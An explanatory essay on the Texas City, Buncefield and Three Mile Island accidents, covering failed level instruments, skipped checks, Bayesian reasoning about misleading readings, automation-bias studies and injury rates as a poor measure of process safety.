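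The tower had a pair of sight glasses, windows meant to let a person standing beside it see the liquid, but dark residue had coated the inside of the glass for years. The control board operator knew this, so he did not send anyone to look.

The dirty sight glass also helps explain the bad calibration. A technician adjusting a level transmitter on a working tower needs an independent way to see the true level, and the sight glass was the only one. Without it, a technician could check the transmitter only against an incorrect data sheet.

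### Checks signed off but not done

During the month-long maintenance shutdown before the startup, operators reported problems with both the level transmitter and the sight glass. A revised work order on 10 March called for new isolation valves so that technicians could get at the transmitter. The technicians fitted the valves, but supervisors then decided that the schedule left too little time to repair the transmitter and postponed the work until after the startup. Investigators found no record of any work on the transmitter in the previous five years.

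The startup procedure required a check of all alarms and instruments. On 22 March, instrument technicians had started checking the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time. Most of the alarms went untested, but the supervisor initialled the procedure to say the checks were complete. Operators had also found that a valve for venting gas from the top of the tower would not move. They reported this to a supervisor, who wrote no work order and signed a statement that all the control valves had been tested and worked. A trainee, on his supervisor's instructions, initialled the steps confirming that staffing was adequate and unsafe conditions had been corrected.

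BP had another safeguard, a formal pre-startup safety review that required a technical team to check the equipment and senior managers to authorise the startup. The review did not take place because the coordinator responsible for that part of the refinery did not know it applied.

Seven months after the accident, Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reported the investigators' finding that BP should not have started the tower with known faults in its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve.

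The missing checks might not have caught these faults. A proper test should have exposed the jammed switch, but the refinery had left the tower's level instruments off its list of critical instruments, so technicians working through the critical alarms might never have tested it. The instruments were left off even though a safety review had relied on the transmitter and its alarm to conclude that overfilling was not credible. The calibration error would have been even harder to find, because a technician who carefully set the transmitter to match its data sheet would have reintroduced the same kind of error.

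### Would a correct transmitter have helped?

A transmitter calibrated for hot raffinate would have read 100 percent from before the day shift began until the explosion, whether the tower held 13 feet of liquid or 158.

A reading stuck at 100 percent might have led the operator to stop the overfilling in time. It would have broken his own rule of staying within the transmitter's span. He also expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and the false reading did fall. A reading that stayed the same for three hours might have led him to ask where the feed was going. At 11:16 a.m. he still had nearly two hours to drain the tower. When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., he started opening the outlet within about a minute.

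The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 startups of the tower between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the accident. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the transmitter's span, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Excluding the accident, operators had filled the tower past the top of the scale in 14 of 18 startups without a disaster.

The operators ran the level high on purpose. It tended to swing widely during a startup, and if it fell too far, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid and be damaged. Nobody had taught them to fear a high level in the same way. Across the 19 startups, the 72 percent alarm went off 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and stayed on for about five hours. A transmitter reading of 100 percent early in a startup was familiar to this crew.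 It might have begun to worry them after an hour or two, but nobody can say exactly when.

The same doubt applies to the switch. If it had worked, it would have sounded during the night and stayed on all morning beside the other alarm. A clean sight glass would have been full. Even with every level instrument on the tower working perfectly, the operator would have learned only that the liquid was somewhere above nine feet, which was about where he had already decided he wanted it.

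BP's final report attributed the overfilling to a failure to follow procedures, according to Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation*. A BP spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* said that the company's investigators had assumed in their interim report that the back-up alarms had not worked. BP still dismissed several employees.

BP has a good case that following the procedure would have kept the tower from overflowing. The procedure told the operator to put the outlet valve under automatic control with a target of 50 percent. The controller used the same transmitter and opened the valve when the reading was too high. On the day of the accident, the reading stayed at or above 78 percent until the tower was about to overflow, so the controller would have kept trying to drain the tower from the moment the feed restarted. The transmitter was badly calibrated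 but still good enough for the controller to do this. It misled the crew because an operator had taken over from the controller and interpreted the reading differently.

"Failure to follow procedures" explains little about why the operator had taken over the valve. In earlier startups, operators had often run the valve by hand and kept the level high to control swings that the procedure did not mention. The procedure also did not cover stopping a startup halfway and handing it to another shift. Only one of the 19 startups had stayed within both the transmitter's span and the pressure limits. The records were on the refinery's computers, but the engineers and supervisors said they had been unaware of the deviations, and nobody investigated any of the 18 earlier startups.

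A plainer warning came in February 1994, when another distillation tower in the same unit overfilled. Its level reading reached 91 percent and stayed there while operators spent 24 hours trying to bring the level down. A blockage at the pumps kept the liquid in. Relief valves opened, and a large vapour cloud escaped from the same blowdown system but did not ignite.

The 2005 crew had no instrument that could distinguish a level slightly above normal from a nearly full tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, drawing on the work of distillation specialist Henry Kister, listed devices that could have done so, including a second displacer higher up and a transmitter that compares the pressure at two heights in the tower. The pressure transmitter could have tracked the rise because each foot of liquid adds to the pressure on the base. By a rough calculation, raffinate at the 6.5 feet specified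 in the procedure exerts just under 2 pounds per square inch on the base, and by 1 p.m. on 23 March the liquid was exerting about 40.

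## Why did both the tank gauge and the back-up switch fail at Buncefield?

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot was designed with better protection than the tower at Texas City. Its gauge could measure petrol above the normal working limit, and a separate switch at a higher level was supposed to stop the filling. On the night of 10 December 2005 the gauge stuck, and the switch could not respond because a lever on it was out of position. The two faults were mechanically unrelated, but they coincided because nobody had fixed the gauge or knew that the switch was disabled.

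### A delivery too big for the tank

Total ran this part of the depot day to day for Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, its joint venture with Chevron. On the Saturday evening, Tank 912 began to receive unleaded petrol through a pipeline that another company's staff controlled from Kingsbury, in Warwickshire. In the later damages case, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, the judge, Steel (2009), put the delivery at 8,400 cubic metres. The tank could take only 4,971 cubic metres before reaching its High alarm level, so a supervisor would have to switch the flow to another tank during the night.

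| Time | In and around Tank 912 | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol began to flow in | Two supervisors, Graham Nash and Mark Forde, took over at 19:00 |
| 01:30 | Filling continued | Staff finished a stock check and reported nothing abnormal |
| 03:05 | The petrol kept rising | The gauge reading stopped at 12.188 metres |
| About 03:29 | The petrol passed the High alarm level, 12.630 metres | No alarm |
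| About 03:34 | The petrol passed the High-High alarm level, 12.730 metres | No alarm |
| About 03:55 (calculated) | The petrol reached the height of the independent switch, 13.114 metres | No alarm; the pipeline valves stayed open |
| By 05:37 | Petrol was spilling from vents in the roof | The reading had not changed |
| 05:38 | A white mist appeared on security cameras | |
| 05:50 | The mist began to drift off the site | A tanker driver reported a strong smell of petrol and a strange mist |
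| 05:53 | The flow into the tank rose from about 550 to 890 cubic metres an hour, and then to over 900 | Nobody told the supervisors about the change; Forde went out to look |
| 05:59 | The tank was still overflowing | Forde radioed that a tank seemed to have split; Nash diverted a pipeline |
| 06:01 | The vapour exploded | Someone had just pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump |

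The time of 03:55 follows from the other figures. The petrol rose 0.54 metres in the 29 minutes after the gauge stuck, or about 1.1 metres an hour. At that rate it needed another 21 minutes to reach the switch, so a working switch would have stopped the filling more than an hour and a half before 05:37.

Nash's response at 05:59 had no effect on the spill because he diverted the wrong pipeline. He thought Tank 912 was filling from the Finaline, a line from Humberside that the supervisors controlled themselves, but the Finaline was filling Tank 915. The COMAH Competent Authority attributed this kind of confusion to poor shift handovers and the overlapping windows on the gauging screen.

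Accounts differ on when the overflow began. An early trade press report, Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls*, gave 05:20. In 2006, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the official inquiry, published the same time as a calculation of when the tank would have been full. Mr Justice Steel repeated it. In its 2011 report, the Competent Authority said petrol was spilling by 05:37.

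The estimates of how much petrol escaped differ in the same way. At 550 cubic metres an hour until 05:53 and 900 after that, a spill that began at 05:37 would have released about 267,000 litres by 06:01, which fits the Competent Authority's figure of "over 250 000 litres". A spill that began at 05:20 would have released about 420,000 litres, or a little over 300 tonnes, which fits the judge's figure of some 300 tonnes. These matches don't show which start time is right, because each volume may well have been calculated from the corresponding start time.

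The later time is better because it comes from the regulators' account, published after more than four years of investigation and the end of the criminal trial. It is also the latest the overflow could have begun, since the cameras recorded vapour a minute later. The overflow could have started earlier, because vapour could have collected behind the wall around the tank before flowing into a camera's view.

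### How the gauge measured level, and how it stuck

Tank 912 had a servo gauge, in which a motor moves the sensing part up and down. A small weight, again called a displacer, hangs on a wire from a drum at the top of the tank and rests at the surface of the liquid. The displacer at Texas City stayed in one place while liquid rose around it, but this one follows the surface. When the level rises, the extra buoyancy reduces the pull on the wire, and the motor winds in wire until the pull returns to its set value. The instrument works out the level by subtraction:

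level = height of the drum above the tank floor − length of wire let out

For example, if the drum is at 16 metres and 4 metres of wire are out, the level is 12 metres. If the drum jams and the liquid then rises to 13 metres, there are still 4 metres of wire out, so the gauge still reads 12. The gauge directly measures how far the drum has turned, which is an excellent proxy for the level as long as the drum can turn freely.

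Stiff gears, worn bearings or a wire that winds badly onto the drum can make such a gauge stick. Nobody established why the one on Tank 912 stuck, although Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, worked on it more than once.

The tank's three gauge alarms failed along with the gauge because they depended on its reading, which had stuck at 12.188 metres. The High and High-High alarms were set above that, at 12.630 and 12.730 metres. A supervisor could choose the limit for the other alarm, "user high". An alarm set below 12.188 metres could have sounded that night, but only before the gauge stuck.

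The tank's three alarms were set at different heights but all relied on the same gauge. They protected against an inattentive supervisor, who might miss the first alarm but hear the second, but not against a jammed drum in the gauge. More alarms on that gauge would not have helped with a jam. The supervisors filled tanks by waiting for the alarms, so they had no other prompt to act.

### How much petrol entered while the display stood still?

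The following calculation takes the flow as a steady 550 cubic metres an hour from 03:05 to 05:37, which is 2 hours and 32 minutes:

petrol added = 550 × 2.53 = about 1,390 cubic metres

That is about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's stated capacity of 6 million, but the display showed no increase.

The tank could still take much more petrol when its display read 96.41 percent full, apparently because the system measured the percentage against a working limit well below the top of the tank. If 12.188 metres is 96.41 percent, then 100 percent is 12.64 metres, almost exactly the High alarm level.

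The flat reading on Tank 912 could have been right only if petrol was leaving the tank as fast as the pipeline was filling it, at 550 cubic metres an hour. That is about 400 tonnes an hour, or nine loads for the largest road tankers that used the depot, through the small hours of a Sunday morning. Tanks at Buncefield did sometimes fill from a pipeline while they supplied the bays where road tankers loaded, but Tank 915 was supplying the bays at the time.

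The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the flow rate. The supervisors could see this directly for the Finaline, but for the pipeline filling Tank 912 they had no independent display of the flow, or even of whether the line was running. The Competent Authority noted that in theory they could work out the flow from how fast the tank was filling. That method relied on the gauge, and with a stuck gauge the calculated flow would have been zero. A supervisor who noticed the flat reading could have concluded that Kingsbury had stopped pumping, and he would have seen nothing else on his screens to suggest otherwise. To check, he would have had to telephone someone or measure the tank by hand.

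He had one other clue, which was that the reading had stopped rising even though the delivery was far from finished. Before 03:05 it had been climbing by roughly a metre an hour, so two readings ten minutes apart should have differed by nearly 20 centimetres.

### Fourteen stickings in fifteen weeks

Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005, and by 11 December its gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week.

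When the gauge stuck, supervisors sometimes raised it to its highest position and let it settle back onto the petrol, which they called "stowing". This was quick and often got the reading moving again, but it didn't fix whatever had made the gauge stick. At other times they called in Motherwell, whose staff got the gauge working again.

The operations co-ordinator had devised an electronic defect log for the site, but it did not include the 14 times the gauge stuck. Supervisors tended not to log a fault that they or Motherwell had quickly put right, understandably, since a defect log seems to be a list of things that need fixing, and a stowed gauge no longer needed fixing. Only a record of faults that had apparently gone away could have shown how often the gauge stuck, which was the most important fact about it.

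Other records did not fill the gap. Eight supervisors shared the work in 12-hour shifts, so each would have seen only some of the 14 times the gauge stuck. They tried to allow 15 minutes for a handover, but this time was unpaid. The handover form asked only about the Finaline and recorded conditions at the end of the shift, so it had no place for a gauge that had stuck and recovered earlier in the shift.

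The operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. Motherwell was better placed to see the pattern because it knew how often the site had called it out for the gauge, but it never reviewed those call-outs together or asked whether the gauge was reliable. Outside auditors also missed the problem because they checked whether the site had systems, not whether anyone used them.

Some people on the site had doubts, and one supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. But each successful stowing gave the supervisors a reason to think they could manage the fault, which they could do only when somebody noticed that the gauge had stuck. Before the accident, it had never stuck unnoticed for long enough, with the tank close enough to full, to cause an overflow.

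### The independent switch and its lever

The high-level switch used none of the gauge's parts. TAV Engineering, a British manufacturer, had made it, and Motherwell fitted it to Tank 912 on 1 July 2004. It worked like this:

- Inside the tank, a lid floated on the petrol and rose with it. A weight hung from the switch above the lid.
- When the lid reached the weight, it pushed the weight up, which allowed a magnet inside the switch to rise.
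- The magnet came level with a reed switch, a pair of thin metal contacts that move when a magnet is close.
- The contacts changed position, which sounded an alarm and sent the signal to close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

TAV added a check lever on the outside so that regular testing wouldn't require overfilling the tank. A technician could raise the lever to lift the magnet and set off the alarm with the tank at any level. The lever had three positions.

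| Position of the lever | What happened to the magnet | Effect on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | It was free to rise when the lid lifted the weight | Normal protection |
| Raised | The lever lifted it to the reed switch | The alarm sounded, as a test |
| Lowered | The lever held it down, out of reach of the reed switch | No protection |

With the lever down, the lid could still rise and push up the weight, but stops inside the switch kept the magnet from rising with it. The reed switch therefore stayed in the position for a normal level, however high the petrol rose.

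The lower position existed because TAV sold the same device to customers who wanted a warning when a tank was running low. On those tanks, a technician tested the switch by pushing the lever down. Tank 912 needed only a high-level alarm, so the lower position had no use there, and the Competent Authority called it a risk that was "unnecessary to run".

Lowering the lever on Tank 912's switch did not set off an alarm. The magnet normally sat below the reed switch and had to rise to trigger it, so pushing it further down changed nothing in the circuit. TAV also made switches in which the magnet sat beside the reed switch while the level was normal and held its contacts closed. Moving the lever either way on those switches took the magnet away and sounded the alarm, so a technician who left the lever down would have been alerted at once.

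The monthly test could not detect the fault and could easily cause it. A technician who found the lever hanging down would raise it to the top, hear the alarm and record a pass. If he then let the lever drop, the switch was disabled again. Each test result could be correct at the time, even though the switch gave no protection between tests. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned other sites about this in July 2006. According to a later version of that warning, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), an unlocked switch could be out of action even though it seemed to work normally when tested.

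The test also didn't check the first step in the chain, which was whether the floating lid would reach the weight and lift it. When a technician lifted the lever, the test showed only that the magnet, the contacts and the alarm worked.

### What the padlock was for

After each test, the technician was supposed to return the switch's lever to the horizontal and padlock it there. Mr Justice Steel found that the switch on Tank 912 was out of position because nobody had padlocked it after a recent test. It is uncertain whether someone left the lever down or it fell later under its own weight.

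TAV's older switches depended less on the padlock. HSE's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches*, a set of instructions for checking them, describes two designs. Switches made from 1987 to 1996 had a small plate in place of the lever. After a test, the technician turned the plate into a slot in the body of the switch, and the padlock secured it there as an extra precaution. From December 1996, TAV used a lever that stuck out from the side and had no slot to rest in. Although the padlock looked the same, it was now the only thing that kept the lever level, and the switch needed it to work.

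TAV did not make this clear to its customers. It knew that its switches went into hazardous installations but did not ask what this one was for. If it had asked, it would have learned that the lower position had no use there. A rigorous review of the new design might also have caught the problem, simply by asking what would happen if somebody left the padlock off.

Motherwell, which ordered and installed the switch, had experienced staff, but they thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Such protection could seem unnecessary on a fenced site with a staffed control room, and they installed the switch without the padlock. They did not obtain the technical information from TAV that would have corrected them, so they could not pass it on to the depot.

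The depot's staff tested the switch periodically without knowing that the padlock mattered. The site's safety report called for a formal review whenever critical equipment was replaced. The new switch had a different test lever, which was the kind of change that warranted a review, but none took place. The Competent Authority held that the site operator should have understood how its safety equipment worked, particularly given the expertise available inside large oil companies.

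The depot's earlier record suggests that it did not treat the switches as essential. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the new switch arrived. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had gone at least nine months without a working switch.

These gaps mattered more because the gauge kept sticking, and each time it did, the depot relied more heavily on the switch. Whenever the switch was out of action, the depot relied entirely on the gauge. The two devices shared no working parts, but the same contractor maintained both, their shared fault log omitted most of the faults, and nobody in management looked at the two devices together.

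It is hard to blame the last person to touch the lever, who had probably never learned what the padlock did. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, describes the padlock as a constraint that TAV had placed on maintenance technicians two companies away. TAV needed to explain the reason for it to Motherwell, and Motherwell to the depot, but the explanation was lost between TAV and Motherwell. Elliott also notes that a different design could have removed the need for the constraint. TAV made such a change after the accident, adding a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal even if the technician hasn't read the manual.

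In July 2010 the Crown Court fined Total £2.6 million and Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1.45 million for safety and pollution offences. It fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each. The fines do not reliably show how much each company contributed to the switch's failure, because the larger ones also covered management of the whole site and groundwater pollution.

### The stop button

The emergency stop button on the gauging screen fit the same pattern. Nobody had ever connected it, and Motherwell's staff never tested it, so the supervisors who thought it worked went on believing that.

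The missing connection left the supervisors with few ways to stop the flow into Tank 912. A working emergency button in the control room could shut down the Finaline, but not the pipeline from Kingsbury. To stop that pipeline, somebody had to telephone another terminal or go to a manual call point on the neighbouring site. Only the high-level switch could stop it automatically.

A working button would probably not have prevented the explosion. The supervisors first heard of the mist at 05:50. By then vapour was already leaving the site, and more than 100 cubic metres of petrol had escaped, even by the later estimate of when the overflow began. The valves might have taken several minutes to close. If Nash had pressed a working button as soon as the driver called, he could have cut off much of the faster flow that began at 05:53, which added about 15 cubic metres a minute. To prevent the overflow,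 somebody would have had to press it before the tank was full, when the screen still showed the petrol 44 centimetres below the High alarm level.

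## Why were the false readings believed?

A reading is evidence about a plant only if it would probably have been different with the plant in a different state. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. If a valve has a 2 percent chance of being stuck open, the odds that it is stuck are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Then

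odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if the valve is stuck ÷ probability of the reading if it is closed

A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a stuck valve by ten, a ratio of one tenth divides them by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### What the dark lamp was worth

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's lamp went dark whenever the circuit cut power to the valve, whether the valve closed or stuck open. A dark lamp was therefore no evidence that the valve had closed (a likelihood ratio of 1).

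Suppose that such a valve sticks open once in every 50 times it operates. An operator should put the odds of a stuck valve at 1 to 49 both before and after seeing the dark lamp, because the lamp goes dark whether the valve closes or sticks open. The crew treated the lamp as if it were a reliable sensor on the valve itself. If such a sensor wrongly showed "closed" for one stuck valve in 1,000 and nearly always showed "closed" for a closed one, its likelihood ratio would be about 0.001, and a "closed" reading would lower the odds of a stuck valve to about 1 to 49,000.

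The operators' reasoning was sound given what they thought the lamp measured. They were wrong about how the lamp was wired, and thinking more carefully about the valve would not have corrected that mistake.

The falling level reading at Texas City was nearly as uninformative, because the reading could fall both in a normal startup and in an overfilled tower that was heating up. With any test, including an AI evaluation, it also matters how likely the result would have been if the property being tested for were missing.

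### When is it reasonable to trust a gauge?

Most instruments are right nearly all the time, and nobody could run a plant while doubting every one of them. The gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield shows how reasonable trust can become unreasonable within ten minutes. It stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the accident. If each episode had lasted an hour, the gauge would have been stuck for 14 of 2,448 hours, and a supervisor checking the screen at random times would have seen a correct reading more than 99 percent of the time.

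Now suppose the reading stands still for ten minutes during a delivery. A stuck gauge always does this. A working gauge does it only if the delivery has paused or petrol is leaving as fast as it arrives, which might happen in one such period out of 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, so the odds that the gauge is stuck become 100 to 174, a probability of 36 percent.

Watching the gauge for another ten minutes would add little evidence, because the reading would also stay flat if the delivery had paused. Phoning the pipeline's controllers would add much more. If they say they are still pumping, and that answer is 20 times as likely with a stuck gauge as with a working one, the odds that the gauge is stuck rise to 2,000 to 174, a probability of 92 percent.

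The result depends heavily on the fault history. A supervisor who knew of only two of the 14 times the gauge stuck would start from odds of about 1 to 1,200, and after the same ten minutes he would put the probability of a stuck gauge at only 8 percent. His arithmetic would be correct, but his starting odds would be wrong because the depot's fault log was incomplete.

Even 8 percent would justify a telephone call, though, because the call takes a minute or two and an overflow can destroy the depot. How far to trust a gauge therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as on the gauge's record. A reading good enough for planning the next day's deliveries may not be good enough when a tank is nearly full.

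### Experiments on over-reliance

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied how people work with an automatic aid that is usually right. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task, and half of the students had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and prompted them when something needed attention. The aid failed to prompt them for six events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of those events, and students with it to only 59 percent.

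The computer also gave wrong advice on six occasions, contradicting gauges that the students knew were reliable. The students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time. This is the more troubling result for a control room, because the students had the correct information in front of them.

People miss far more of an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993), volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures, so over-reliance was partly a way of dividing limited attention.

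These volunteers were not trained plant operators, and their aids recommended actions or handled faults, while a lamp or gauge only displays a state. The closest match is Buncefield, where the supervisors relied on alarms when filling tanks and had many other tasks.

Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. It found that excessive trust and limited attention only partly explain automation bias, which also depends on professional experience and the effort needed to verify the machine's output. At all three plants, verifying a display took more effort than reading it.

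### Explaining away one sign at a time

Relying too much on one instrument becomes more dangerous when people explain away each contradictory sign separately. The crew at Three Mile Island did this with the hot drain pipe, the water in the sump and the shaking pumps.

Each excuse was plausible, but Bayes' rule shows why that was not enough. If we again start from odds of 1 to 49 that the valve is stuck open, and each of three signs is five times as likely with an open valve as with a closed one, no single sign is strong evidence.

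| Signs taken into account | Odds that the valve is stuck open | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Two | 25 to 49 | 34% |
| Three | 125 to 49 | 72% |

Someone who dismisses the first sign because it has an innocent explanation goes back to 2 percent before considering the second. If he treats every sign this way, he never gets above 9 percent, however many appear. An innocent explanation should reduce the weight given to a sign, but seldom to zero.

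The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent for a given valve position, meaning that one sign does not make another more likely. Two thermometers on the same pipe would count almost as one sign. A hot pipe and a flooded sump are closer to separate evidence, although a single leak from elsewhere might cause both.

### Who was to blame?

Inquiries disagreed about how much to blame the operators. BP's own investigation of Texas City stressed departures from procedure, and the operators had departed from it by keeping the outlet valve closed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed that they had, but objected to ending the analysis there. It quoted a warning from the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Many inquiries, that board wrote, identify the broken part and the person closest to it, then have the part repaired and the person retrained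 or replaced, which leaves the underlying problem in place.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the operators' mistakes to conditions that managers controlled. The operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training department from 28 people to eight, and it had no simulators for practising abnormal situations. A staffing assessment had recommended a second control board operator for every startup of the unit, but managers did not assign one.

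In July 2004 the refinery's managers presented a strategy for complying with regulations to the BP executive in charge of refining and marketing worldwide. They planned to save money by relying where possible on "more people-dependent and operational controls" rather than new hardware, and acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". This document in particular weakens BP's position, because a company that makes this choice cannot treat a human error eight months later as a surprise.

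BP's account and the regulator's are compatible. Following the procedure would probably have prevented this accident, but the organisational findings concern future accidents, which may involve other units and other mistakes. Within five months of the explosion, equipment failures in other units caused two further serious accidents at Texas City, and retraining the tower's crew would not have prevented either.

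The same dispute arose over Three Mile Island. Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause, since the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed about the pumps, but it also found that the operators' training was "greatly deficient" and that the relevant procedures were confusing enough that a reader could conclude he should do what the operators did. It concluded that, given all these deficiencies, such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

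MIT Technology Review recounts an anecdote from John Kemeny, the commission's chairman. The head of training at one manufacturer proudly told the commission that his most important improvement had been to ban engineers from taking part in training. Engineers had been giving many of the lectures, and operators could not understand them. The ban may have made the lectures clearer, but it also removed the people most likely to know what a lamp was wired to.

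*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the nuclear energy blog Atomic Insights, goes further. It accepts that switching off the pumps was an error but questions whether the operators were responsible, because they were following their training. Once the pumps were off, the plant was also outside the conditions its designers had analysed for a small leak.

The control panel and the training explain the misreading at Three Mile Island better than anyone's carelessness does, because other competent people with different training had similar trouble. Operators at Davis-Besse had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier, and the President's Commission found that managers and engineers at Three Mile Island also had difficulty understanding what was happening after they took charge.

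Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant and its control panel, had received warnings. It recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it, and it never systematically assessed how the control room would work in a serious accident. An operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the President's Commission found that they took no corrective action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no office that examined how people and machines worked together, and the President's Commission described a persistent assumption at the agency that engineered equipment was enough to keep a plant safe.

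Operators can still be at fault, and organisational failures don't all have the same cause. The U.S. inquiry treated cost-cutting as a central factor at Texas City. At Buncefield, according to the COMAH Competent Authority, the judge who sentenced the companies said that the prosecution had not made cost-cutting a major feature of its case, and that the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

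### Judging the decisions without knowing the outcome

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows which instrument was wrong. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described giving people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won said it had been 57 percent likely. They were largely unaware that knowing the result had affected their estimates.

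Hindsight bias makes the crew's errors look more obvious than they were. The crew had seen the drain pipe hot for weeks, so a temperature of 230°F was weaker evidence to them than it seems to someone who knows that the valve was open. Hindsight can distort judgements about managers just as much. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews, and a search on that scale would turn up alarming memos at many refineries that never exploded.

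Evidence recorded before the accident is a partial remedy. Eight days before the explosion, a Texas City safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The site had averaged about three deaths every four years since the 1970s, so making this forecast required little more than knowing the site's history. The forecast did not mention the tower. It is good evidence that managers knew the refinery was dangerous, but not that they could have predicted this accident.

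The startup records are a fairer basis for criticism, because anyone could have drawn the right conclusion from them at the time. Operators had filled the tower past the transmitter's range in 14 earlier startups without a disaster, which understandably made a high level seem harmless. But if each such startup had carried a 19 percent risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 14 safely:

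(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ = about 0.05

Fourteen successful startups could not rule out a risk of almost one in five. The earlier startups may also have been less severe than the last one.

### The injury rate as an instrument

Managers were reading instruments too. The one that BP's executives watched most closely was the rate of recordable injuries, which counts injuries for every 100 full-time workers in a year. The calculation is

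injury rate = number of injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year of 2,000 hours each. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP's version included them but gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury.

A refinery with 1,800 workers and 18 injuries in a year has a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. If it has 12 injuries and three deaths the next year, BP's method gives a rate of 0.83, and the chart shows a 17 percent improvement.

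In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to the executive in charge of refining and marketing. A contractor had died there in a fall two months earlier, and by the end of the year three people had died in accidents at the site.

The injury rate is a reasonable measure of injuries, most of which come from frequent, minor accidents such as trips and falls. A company can reduce those with handrails and seat belts, but these don't fix a jammed level switch. A refinery could have a low injury rate whether its instruments were well maintained or broken, so a low rate provides almost no evidence about process safety (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

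Underreporting could also distort the injury rate. The refinery's own 2005 plan listed the risk that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. When people are afraid to report injuries, the rate can fall because fewer people are hurt or because fewer injuries are reported.

Other measures, closer to the danger, were getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
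|---|---|---|
| Releases of material from pipes and vessels | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety actions that staff had completed | 95% | 79% |

Managers dropped the second measure from the bonus formula in 2003. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of the process safety losses across BP's refineries that year. He also co-wrote an article, published the same year, on the lessons of three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. It warned that measures such as days away from work were a poor indication of process safety.

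A further warning came in January 2005, when consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The head of the refinery accepted the findings. Yet when he summarised them for his supervisors on 17 March, six days before the tower exploded, he added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

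BP's head of health and safety for refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, the executives had contrary evidence but gave more weight to the reassuring number.

Information was also lost as reports moved up to senior management. Staff combined the refineries' safety reports, then combined the results into a report for the group chief executive. The 2004 version praised "real advancements" in safety performance but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

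Like BP, the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections nationally on sites where those rates were high, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it gave less attention to rare, catastrophic accidents as a result. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that relying too heavily on injury rates had impaired BP's view of process safety risks at its American refineries.

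### How overfilling became "not credible"

Engineers who assess a plant's hazards set aside events too unlikely to design for. At Texas City, a safety review of the unit's relief system put overfilling the tower in this category, citing the level transmitter and its alarm.

That conclusion is reasonable if the instruments work. Suppose the refinery starts the tower four times a year and one startup in ten would overfill it unless an instrument prompted somebody to act. Without instruments, that is one overfilling every two and a half years. With two independent instruments that each fail one time in 100, it is one every 25,000 years. If both instruments are already out of order, it is one every two and a half years again. These rates are invented, but they show that almost all of the reassurance came from assuming that the instruments were maintained.

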